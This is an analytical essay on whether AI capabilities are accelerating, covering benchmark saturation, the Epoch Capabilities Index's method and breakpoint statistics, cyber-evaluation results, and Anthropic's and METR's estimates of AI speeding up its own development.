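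This matters because developers can't afford to train a large model many times. Suppose a bigger model has an 80% chance of landing in the high group and a smaller one has a 20% chance. The average over many training runs would rise gradually with size, but a developer who trained one model of each size would probably see a jump. Larger models would still score higher on average, but part of the jump would be luck.

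*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* tracks several continuous properties of a small model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, within a single training run and finds that several of them change abruptly at the same time. A scoring threshold could not easily produce that pattern, but a change in a small model's vocabulary is very different from a new ability in a commercial model.

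Other critics accept that the scores rise but dispute that the model has gained a new ability. Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), attribute the supposed emergent abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from the examples in the prompt. On this view, a larger model may score well because it is better at working out the task from the examples.

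### Model size and model generations are different axes

Most of this research compares models of different sizes, or the same model at different points in training. A new generation can differ in many other ways, including its training data and methods, and it may not be larger. Du and colleagues give the example of Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, which did better on MMLU than GPT-3 with 175 billion because it was trained on more text and better-filtered data.

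Models trained with similar compute can gain the same ability at very different sizes. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, DeepMind's Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to do clearly better than chance on MMLU, while its Chinchilla needed 70 billion. Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed. A size threshold in one model family is therefore a poor guide to which future release will show a jump.

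The arithmetic of multi-step tasks does carry over, because it depends on the success rate per step, not on what caused that rate to rise. Pre-training loss would be a more useful axis than size, but it has limits here too. Du and colleagues held the data, the division of text into tokens and the model design constant, but successive generations of commercial models usually differ in at least some of these, so a loss of 2.2 on one company's training text may not mean the same as 2.2 on another's.

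### Completion and risk levels

Partial scores are more informative than completion counts for forecasting, because they can show a model getting closer before it completes any run. Full completion may matter more for judging present danger, because a model that gets through 22 of the 32 steps has not taken over the simulated network. However, an attacker could do damage before the last step.

Even a low completion rate can be dangerous if an attacker can fail and retry without consequences. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 66%. Failure has no consequences in AISI's simulations, which have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. On a monitored network, a failed first attempt could expose the attacker, so the success rate of a single attempt would matter more.

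Official risk levels create steps by definition. OpenAI has a High and a Critical level for cyber capability. It first treated a model as High at launch in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August OpenAI had delayed the release of its next model, Astra, after the model reached critical hacking abilities in testing. On September 1, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level.

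Every model between the two thresholds gets the same label, whether it has barely passed the first or almost reached the second. Ten equal improvements and one sudden leap would both appear as a single move from High to Critical. The seven months between the two announcements are therefore weak evidence of how fast the underlying ability grew, or whether it grew steadily.

Tests with finer scores show a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, to Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench rose from 27% to 59%. On another Irregular test, which uses real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, 15% to 30% on medium ones and 17% to 39% on hard ones. Most of these scores are averages over many challenges, so they can reflect partial progress even if each challenge is pass-or-fail.

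The same two models look further apart on Zero Energy, a simulated network that AISI built to be harder than The Last Ones. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished none of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 that were not cut short by a technical fault. A set-up error gave the Astra models more access at the start than AISI intended, which may have made the task easier. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the test ran with the model's cyber safeguards off. It also quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

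Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of the elite challenges in Irregular's test, so there is no gap between them at that level. The difference between the two models can therefore appear as a change from nothing to everything, a doubling, or no change, depending on how hard the test is and whether it gives partial credit.

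## The 2024 acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark shows no difference between two models if it is far too hard or far too easy for both. Most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy quickly. According to Epoch AI, a benchmark usually saturates, meaning it stops separating the best models, in one to three years. Measuring a trend over a longer period therefore requires several benchmarks.

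Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks, most of them from developers' own reports. They took the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divided it by the standard error of that gap to get R, and calculated

saturation = exp(−R²)

The result is 1 when the top five models have equal scores and close to 0 when their scores are far apart. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks it was 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues call high. The share of benchmarks with a high result was 43% among those less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, though only eight benchmarks had private questions.

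The count of 29 depends on a generous margin of error. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so a 500-question benchmark counts as having about 22. If the best model scores 80% on that benchmark and the fifth-best scores 75%, saturation is 0.85. Using all 500 questions would give 0.03. The measure also ignores how high the scores are, so a benchmark where the top five models all score 20% would count as saturated too. The leading models have close scores on the 29 benchmarks but have not necessarily mastered them.

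Epoch AI's scores on three mathematics benchmarks show why long trends are hard to measure. GSM8K contains school problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains competition problems, and FrontierMath includes problems up to research level.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17% | | |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 1% | |
| o1-mini | | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | | 91% | 27% |

No column covers the whole range from Llama 2 to GPT-5, but GPT-4 has scores in the first two columns and o1-mini has scores in the last two. The ECI uses overlaps like these to put all the models on one scale.

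### How the index combines benchmarks

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a joint project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It gives each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

σ is the logistic curve, which is flat near 0%, steep in the middle and flat near 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is large if scores climb from near 0% to near 100% within a narrow range of capability, as they would if all the questions were about equally hard.

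Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1, and the easy test's difficulty is set to 0. Model A takes only the easy test and scores 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, 0. Model B scores 73% on the easy test, which puts its capability at 1, and 12% on the hard test, which puts it 2 below that test's difficulty. The hard test's difficulty is therefore 3. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so its capability is 3. Although A and C share no test, the formula places C three units above A and predicts that C would score 95% on the easy test.

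Real benchmarks have different slopes, and real scores never fit the model exactly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The fit did not use release dates, so it does not force capability to rise steadily over time.

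Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit size. The predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI uses the same method but sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit on Ho and colleagues' scale equals about 24 ECI points.

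This is a form of item response theory, which psychologists developed to place test-takers and questions on one scale. It usually works with individual answers, but Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as a single item because many developers publish only averages. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark in half would double its weight in the fit. A single number per model also hides specialisation. Anthropic's models, for example, tend to do better than the formula predicts on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

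The program fits all the data together, so new data can change old scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.3 in an early edition of the index and 147.1 in September 2026.

### Finding the date of a bend

Epoch AI fitted the trend equation from the first section to the record ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. It fixed the one-off jump, d, at zero, so the fit allowed only a change in slope, g. It tried 5,000 dates for the slope change, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period, and April 8, 2024 gave the smallest sum of squared errors. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it. The slope ratio is 1.85, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration.

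A line that can bend will always fit at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone proves nothing. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for the extra freedom:

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln(n)

Here n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of squared errors, and k is the number of parameters fitted to the data. A lower BIC is better. The straight line has two parameters, its starting level and its slope, and the bent line adds the date of the bend and the size of the slope change. With 17 record-setting models, each extra parameter adds ln(17), or about 2.8, to the BIC, so the two together add 5.7. But the bent line also cuts the squared errors by about 42%, which lowers the first term by about 9. The BIC is 50.4 for the straight line and 47.0 for the bent one. By Epoch AI's calculation, someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now favour the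 bend by 5.7 to 1.

An ordinary p-value would exaggerate the evidence, because it is valid only if the analyst chose the date before seeing the data. Neighbouring dates give nearly the same fit, so suppose the 5,000 candidate dates amount to only five independent tests. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, at least one will look significant 23% of the time when nothing has changed.

To account for searching over possible break dates, the economist Donald Andrews calculated in 1993 how large the biggest test statistic across those dates tends to be when there is no break. If one coefficient may change, the usual 5% threshold is 3.84 for a date chosen in advance and almost 9 for a date found by searching. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach in 1998 to series with several breaks at unknown dates. Epoch AI does not report such a test, but its figures imply a statistic of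 about 10 for the April bend, which is far above the threshold for a date chosen in advance but only a little above the one for a date found by searching. This comparison is rough because Andrews derived his thresholds for long series, and they do not exactly fit a bend in a rising line.

Epoch AI checked the result with a bootstrap, drawing new datasets at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and refitting both lines to each. The bent line had a better BIC than the straight line in about 80% of these datasets. The 90% ranges were 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend. The evidence for an acceleration at some point in that period is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the specific month.

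The early data are sparse. Only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before April 8, 2024, and four of those six came out in the four months to March 2022. Their scores are also very uncertain. DeepMind's Gopher, the first in the series, has a range from 82 to 110. Epoch AI says that leaving out data from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions.

### How soon a real acceleration would show

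Ho and colleagues tested the same kind of search on simulated models whose capability rose linearly and then accelerated. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks and fitted the index only to those scores. They counted an acceleration as detected when the slope after the fitted bend exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio.

With moderate noise, a doubling of the rate was detected within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, since raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, and a fourfold speed-up took almost as long to detect as a twofold one.

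However, in simulations with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average. This rate varied from 14% to 54%, depending on the amount of noise and the length of the period. At the average rate, even if the method caught every real acceleration, a detection would raise the odds of a real one by a factor of only 2.6. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag periods for closer study.

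In the real Epoch Capabilities Index scores from 2023 onward, the estimated growth rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the paper's threshold of 2, so it did not count as a detected acceleration. With the sparser data from 2019 onward included, the ratio was about 1.7 and the estimated change came in mid-2024.

The simulated benchmarks also all followed the logistic formula that the method assumes, so the simulation could not reveal errors that arise when real benchmarks do not follow it.

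### One bend in April or two lines in September

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the acceleration began in April, five months earlier, and even the latest date in its range is three weeks before the release. The acceleration therefore appears to have started too early for reasoning models to have caused it.

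In its newer analysis, Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting non-reasoning models, instead of looking for a single bend.

| Fit | Rate before, or non-reasoning | Rate after, or reasoning | Ratio | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, data from 2023 | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year | 1.95 | April 2024 |
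| Epoch AI, one bent line | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 | April 8, 2024 |
| Epoch AI, two separate lines | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.2 | September 2024, with a jump |

On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals about four months of progress at the later rate. The gap is uncertain because individual models scatter around both lines. For a new record-setting model on that date, the 90% range was 133 to 141 on the reasoning line and 127 to 138 on the non-reasoning line.

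The separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models help explain why the fit dates the acceleration to April 2024. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, it meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. A fit that allows no jump has to steepen well before September to reach the high scores of o1 and its successors, so it tends to date the change too early. On this account, the April bend partly reflects a jump in September.

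But non-reasoning models also seem to have sped up before September 2024. GPT-4, released in March 2023, held the top score for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. Over the next twelve months, the non-reasoning record rose by 11.1 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The rate of 6 points a year is therefore the average of a nearly flat year and one in which non-reasoning models improved almost as fast as reasoning models.

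The flat year may partly reflect how unusual GPT-4 was. If its true score was near the bottom of its 90% range, its rivals were improving through 2023 without setting records. Still, these scores make it hard to attribute the whole acceleration to reasoning models. More plausibly, progress had picked up by mid-2024, and reasoning models then added a jump and perhaps sped it up further.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

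Progress might have been speeding up smoothly all along, rather than following a straight line or a line with a bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of capability.

The first measure was the ECI, and the second was the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which also began rising faster in 2024. The third was an index of mathematical ability that Epoch AI built from answers to individual questions, using item response theory. The fourth was a similar index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks.

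| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + b·t | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | A jump and a new rate for reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | Straight, or bent at one date | The BIC decides whether there is a bend |
| Log-augmented | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | A rate that rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | A rate that rises steadily |
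| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)^p | A rate that rises, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(c·t) | A rate that grows in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Capability becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Flexible curves can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation, which tests each curve on data left out of its fit. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions missed the later ones. It then added the next model to the fit and measured again, repeating this to the end of the series. Epoch AI had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cutoff.

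Frequent releases can make progress look faster, so Epoch AI repeated the comparison with four versions of each series. One included every record-setting model, and another only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave a value for every day, either by holding the record flat until a new model broke it or by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. Epoch AI also removed data points one at a time or in blocks to see whether the ranking changed. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

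Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration.

The reasoning split won, but unlike the other seven curves, it used a label for whether each model was a reasoning model, as well as the model's date. A forecaster in June 2024 did not know that a new kind of model would appear in September. The earliest windows for the ECI also end before the first reasoning model, and Epoch AI does not explain how it fitted the reasoning line to them. The result therefore supports the claim that the two kinds of model follow different trends more strongly than the claim that anyone could have predicted the change.

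Epoch AI notes that on any one measure, some of the smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well as the reasoning split, so the data do not settle the exact rate of growth. It also notes that the "reasoning" label is imprecise. In the same few months, developers began to use more computing power when models answer questions and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and the effects of these changes cannot be separated using the scores.

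The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hard on these fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up in fields where answers are harder to check. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 shows no acceleration because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

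### Whether the scale itself bends

All of these fits assume that a point on the ECI means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that it does not. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but the distance between them comes from the logistic formula. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, we could stretch or squeeze any part of the scale without reordering the models or worsening the fit, and this could bend a straight trend or straighten a bent one.

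The comparison between the two separate lines depends heavily on whether a point represents the same amount of progress across the scale. The non-reasoning records run from 126 to 138 and the reasoning records from 137 to 162, so the two rates come from almost entirely different parts of the scale. If a point above 137 represented 45% as much progress as a point below it, the lines would have the same slope. The jump is less vulnerable to this objection, because stretching the scale cannot change which model scored higher. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and GPT-4.5, released ten weeks later, scored 137.6.

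The essay presents the choice of formula as a fairly minor problem. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well. They do not report whether the April acceleration looked the same under that formula.

The essay's more serious objection is that the mix of benchmarks changed. Many new ones appeared around 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. Suppose that skill in these areas always improves by 3 points a year and every other skill by 1. An index that gives these areas 20% of the weight will rise by 1.4 points a year. If new benchmarks raise that weight to 80%, the index will rise by 2.6 points a year. That would be 1.86 times as fast, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure, even though no skill had started improving faster.

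Some of the evidence fits this account. Benchmarks from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, so they separate models within a narrower range of ability. WeirdML V2, whose mix of tests did not change, shows no acceleration. The mathematics index appears to accelerate less than the ECI, and the slopes of its tests also changed less, though this may be wishful reading, according to the essay. The essay also argues that METR's time horizon has a similar transition between easier and harder sets of tasks. If so, the two accelerations are not independent evidence. The essay describes its case as far from conclusive.

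Ho and colleagues' robustness checks only partly address this. They dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, and the average rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the fits, so a few unusual benchmarks are unlikely to drive the long-run trend. But the check measured the average rate, not the 2024 acceleration, and a random selection of benchmarks still has the same shift towards mathematics and coding in 2024.

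Ho and colleagues also compared benchmarks that major developers report in their own publications with benchmarks that the developers do not report. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the idea that developers inflate the index by training for well-known tests. But the comparison used only benchmarks from 2024 onward, so it cannot show what happened when these replaced the older ones.

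The mathematics index is a better reply because it still accelerates, and a shift from general knowledge to mathematics cannot explain acceleration within a single subject. A shift from school problems to competition and research problems could still explain it.

Running the older models on the newer tests, so that all the models are compared on one fixed set, would only partly solve this problem because the older models score so low. GPT-4 got 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, and a slightly weaker model and a much weaker one would get about the same score. Few tests are both hard enough for the models of 2026 and easy enough for those of 2023, which is why Epoch AI built the index.

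The evidence for some acceleration in mathematics and programming is fairly strong, since it appears on three measures and in both forecasts and fits. The size of the acceleration is much less certain, and the doubling holds only if one ECI point represents roughly the same gain in capability anywhere on the scale.

### The trend in September 2026

Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026 show no second change in the growth rate after the 2024 acceleration. The scores of the 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, lie close to a straight line that rises by 14 points a year. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Claude Mythos Preview scored above the trend on a version of the index that Anthropic calculates for its own models.

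Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, half a point above the line. No model in the next two months of data beat it. The closest was Claude Opus 5, with 161.6 in July. A pause of that length is not evidence of a slowdown, because the record had already gone more than three months without a new holder, from o1 in December 2024 to Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025. The line's 90% range for a new record in early September 2026 was 162 to 171.

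## Claude Mythos Preview, one model above the trend

Epoch AI's public index showed no change in how fast the best models improved between late 2024 and September 2026. But Anthropic, using its own data, estimated in its April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that its models had begun to improve 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before. That estimate depends heavily on the score and date of one model.

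Anthropic tracks the pace of AI progress because of a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic uses the overall pace as a screening test. It reasons that if progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up, although AI could also have offset a slowdown with some other cause. If progress has sped up, the company still has to find out why.

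### The Anthropic ECI

Anthropic's index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), applies Epoch AI's method to different data. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal and external data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable to public ECI scores.

Anthropic builds the trend from the best configuration of each of its own models, keeping only those that set a new company record. It then tries a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and divides the slope after the break by the slope before it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

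Mythos Preview's score is uncertain because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it. In the index's logistic formula, a rise from 95% to 98% on a benchmark represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 72%. When a model scores near the top of a benchmark, a few incorrectly marked questions can therefore change the estimate a lot.

To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range that contained 95% of the resulting scores. The range for Mythos Preview is wide but probably still too narrow, because any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, scores from such subsets vary only half as much as scores from entirely new sets of benchmarks would. The refits also can't reveal a bias in the whole collection, and Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest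 uncertainty.

Anthropic also ran a walk-forward check. For each past release date, it refitted the index using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it first appeared. If so, Mythos Preview's position would not be unusual. Anthropic does not give the result in the text. It also gives conflicting descriptions of its other robustness tests, which removed groups of benchmarks and models. It first calls the slope ratio relatively stable but later writes that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method.

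### Why one model moves the ratio so much

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and its card for that model allows a simple illustration. A line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview stands 5.8 points above it. Suppose that Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, lay exactly on the line. The line rises 2.3 points in two months, so Mythos Preview gained 8.1 points on its predecessor. That is a rate of about 48 points a year, or about 3.5 times the old one. In general,

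slope ratio = 1 + h / (b · Δt)

where h is the new model's height above the old line, b is the old slope and Δt is the time since the breakpoint. Since Δt is only a sixth of a year here, each extra point of height adds 0.44 to the ratio.

| Illustration | Late slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line after two months | 48 | 3.5 |
| Same model and score, announced two months later | 24 | 1.8 |
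| Score two points lower | 36 | 2.7 |
| Breakpoint moved back to Opus 4.5 | 26 | 1.9 |

A two-month delay in the announcement would have halved the ratio without any change to the model. Moving the breakpoint to Opus 4.5 has a similar effect, because the late segment then includes Opus 4.6, which lowers its slope. This probably explains most of the gap between Anthropic's 1.86 and 4.3.

The original 4.3 is higher than the 3.5 in this example because the figures changed between the two cards. A slope of 67.4 points a year implies a gain of about 11 points in two months, while the later figures give a gain of 8.

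Only one model comes after the break, so a one-off jump of 5.8 points and a slope steeper by 35 points a year both fit it exactly. A record set two months after Mythos Preview should be about 2 points higher if the change was a one-off jump, but about 8 points higher if the slope became steeper. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

### Opus 4.7 and the public index

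Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above the old line, which Anthropic considered within the normal scatter. It scored below Mythos Preview, so it set no record and does not enter the frontier series or change the slope ratio. Its score does not show that the trend had returned to normal, because a company can release a cheaper, weaker model at any time, whether its best models are improving steadily or faster than before.

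If Anthropic had found a better training method that it could apply to all its models at once, Opus 4.7 should have improved too, whereas a jump that came from Mythos Preview's size would leave Opus 4.7 on the old trend line. Opus 4.7 may have been too far along in training to benefit from a recent discovery, so its staying on the old line is only weak evidence for the size explanation. Todd also notes, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that it is about five times larger.

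Mythos Preview also stands out less against other companies' models. Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161 on the public ECI and adds that it is probably slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend line for record-setting reasoning models was at about 159 when Anthropic announced the model. The estimate is converted from Anthropic's own scores, so it isn't independent, but it suggests that Anthropic had been behind the best models and caught up. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to programming and other multi-step tasks, while Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics at the top of its scale.

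### What later models added

Anthropic's published estimates were more moderate after April. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports a speed-up of 1.5 or more from the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from the card for Haiku 5.5. It is unclear whether the Opus 5.5 figure is a slope ratio or a broader judgement.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The data included scores for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic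 using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR placed the breakpoint in October 2025, about six months before Mythos Preview. According to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, AECI scores rose by about 15 points a year before that date and about 29 after it. The ratio of the two rates is 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny adds that other reasonable choices of method gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the interval leaves out part of the uncertainty.

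A one-off jump at Mythos Preview probably can't explain all of this. Adding a one-time gain of 5.8 points to the old rate of 15 points a year would have given the company about 21 points in the following year, or 1.4 times the old rate. Gaining 29 points would also require a faster yearly rate. thezvi argues that the public models' scores alone fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in the rate, but that the unreleased models' scores rule this out.

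*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. A jump raises the average rate only once, so on this reading about 24 points a year would be a better guide to the next year than 29.

| Estimate | What it compares | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Three breakpoints, with Mythos Preview as the newest model | 1.86 to 4.3 |
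| Haiku 5.5 card, as reported by thezvi | Anthropic's models, including later ones | About 1.7 |
| METR, November 2026 | Before and after October 2025, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| dprkay | A jump at Mythos Preview plus a change of slope | 1.63 |
| METR, all developers | The same index with other companies' models included | 1.4 |

Globaia attributes the difference between the Haiku 5.5 figure and METR's mainly to the newer unreleased models. Including such models gives a more current picture, but it can make the late slope too steep if they are dated from the end of training and older models from release. For example, Anthropic staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Dating the last model in a one-year series six weeks earlier would raise a ratio of 1.7 to 1.9.

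The lower figure for all developers, 1.4, has two possible explanations. METR considers it closer to the truth if Anthropic trailed its rivals in 2025, since part of Anthropic's later progress would then be catching up. The figure would be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks.

### Anthropic's case against AI as the cause

No slope ratio can show why progress sped up. In April, Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace.

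The most direct evidence came from Anthropic's interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify, who said they had made them without significant help from the models available at the time. Outsiders can't check this. Anthropic gave some external reviewers more detail but withheld it from the public, and it acknowledged that this was the evidence it was least able to substantiate.

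Anthropic also pointed out that the bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so any help from AI would have come from earlier models. This is a good reason not to credit Mythos Preview with the bend, but it doesn't show that AI played no part.

The argument about productivity is easier to test. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic replied that research also needs computing power for experiments, so progress doesn't speed up as much as researchers do. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain that staff reported.

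The speed-up in progress can be modeled as u^e, where u is the productivity gain and e measures how strongly progress depends on it. If doubling the pace of progress requires a 40-fold productivity gain, e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds progress up only 1.3 times. Todd's productivity figures are more pessimistic, but they imply a stronger effect on progress. He puts the true gain at about 1.6 times, following Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and the resulting speed-up at about 1.2 times, which makes e about 0.39. A real fourfold gain would then speed progress up 1.7 times, and a sixfold gain would double it. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends on its estimate of e.

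The productivity figure is also unreliable. Todd cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. METR had also criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report on Opus 4.6 for its small sample and its framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk.

Anthropic's remaining reason was that when staff followed up early claims of major discoveries by Mythos Preview, the model's contributions proved smaller than claimed. In some cases, a person had specified the approach and the model had reliably carried it out. Anthropic acknowledges that it mainly checked positive claims, so the exercise would have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

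Todd thinks AI assistance was too weak in early 2026 to explain Mythos Preview. He finds other explanations more plausible: chance, a catch-up with competitors, or an unusually large increase in training compute. Such an increase would bring later progress forward, but Anthropic could not keep repeating it.

### METR's attribution and a rival explanation

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. This differs from Anthropic's April account, but both could be right because AI's share could have grown during the year. The Indian Express reports that staff using the best internal model estimated a 12-fold productivity gain. With the two values of e above, that gain would speed up progress by a factor of 1.6 or 2.6.

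METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which counts against one of Todd's explanations for the period as a whole. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that new staff, new data or a single breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

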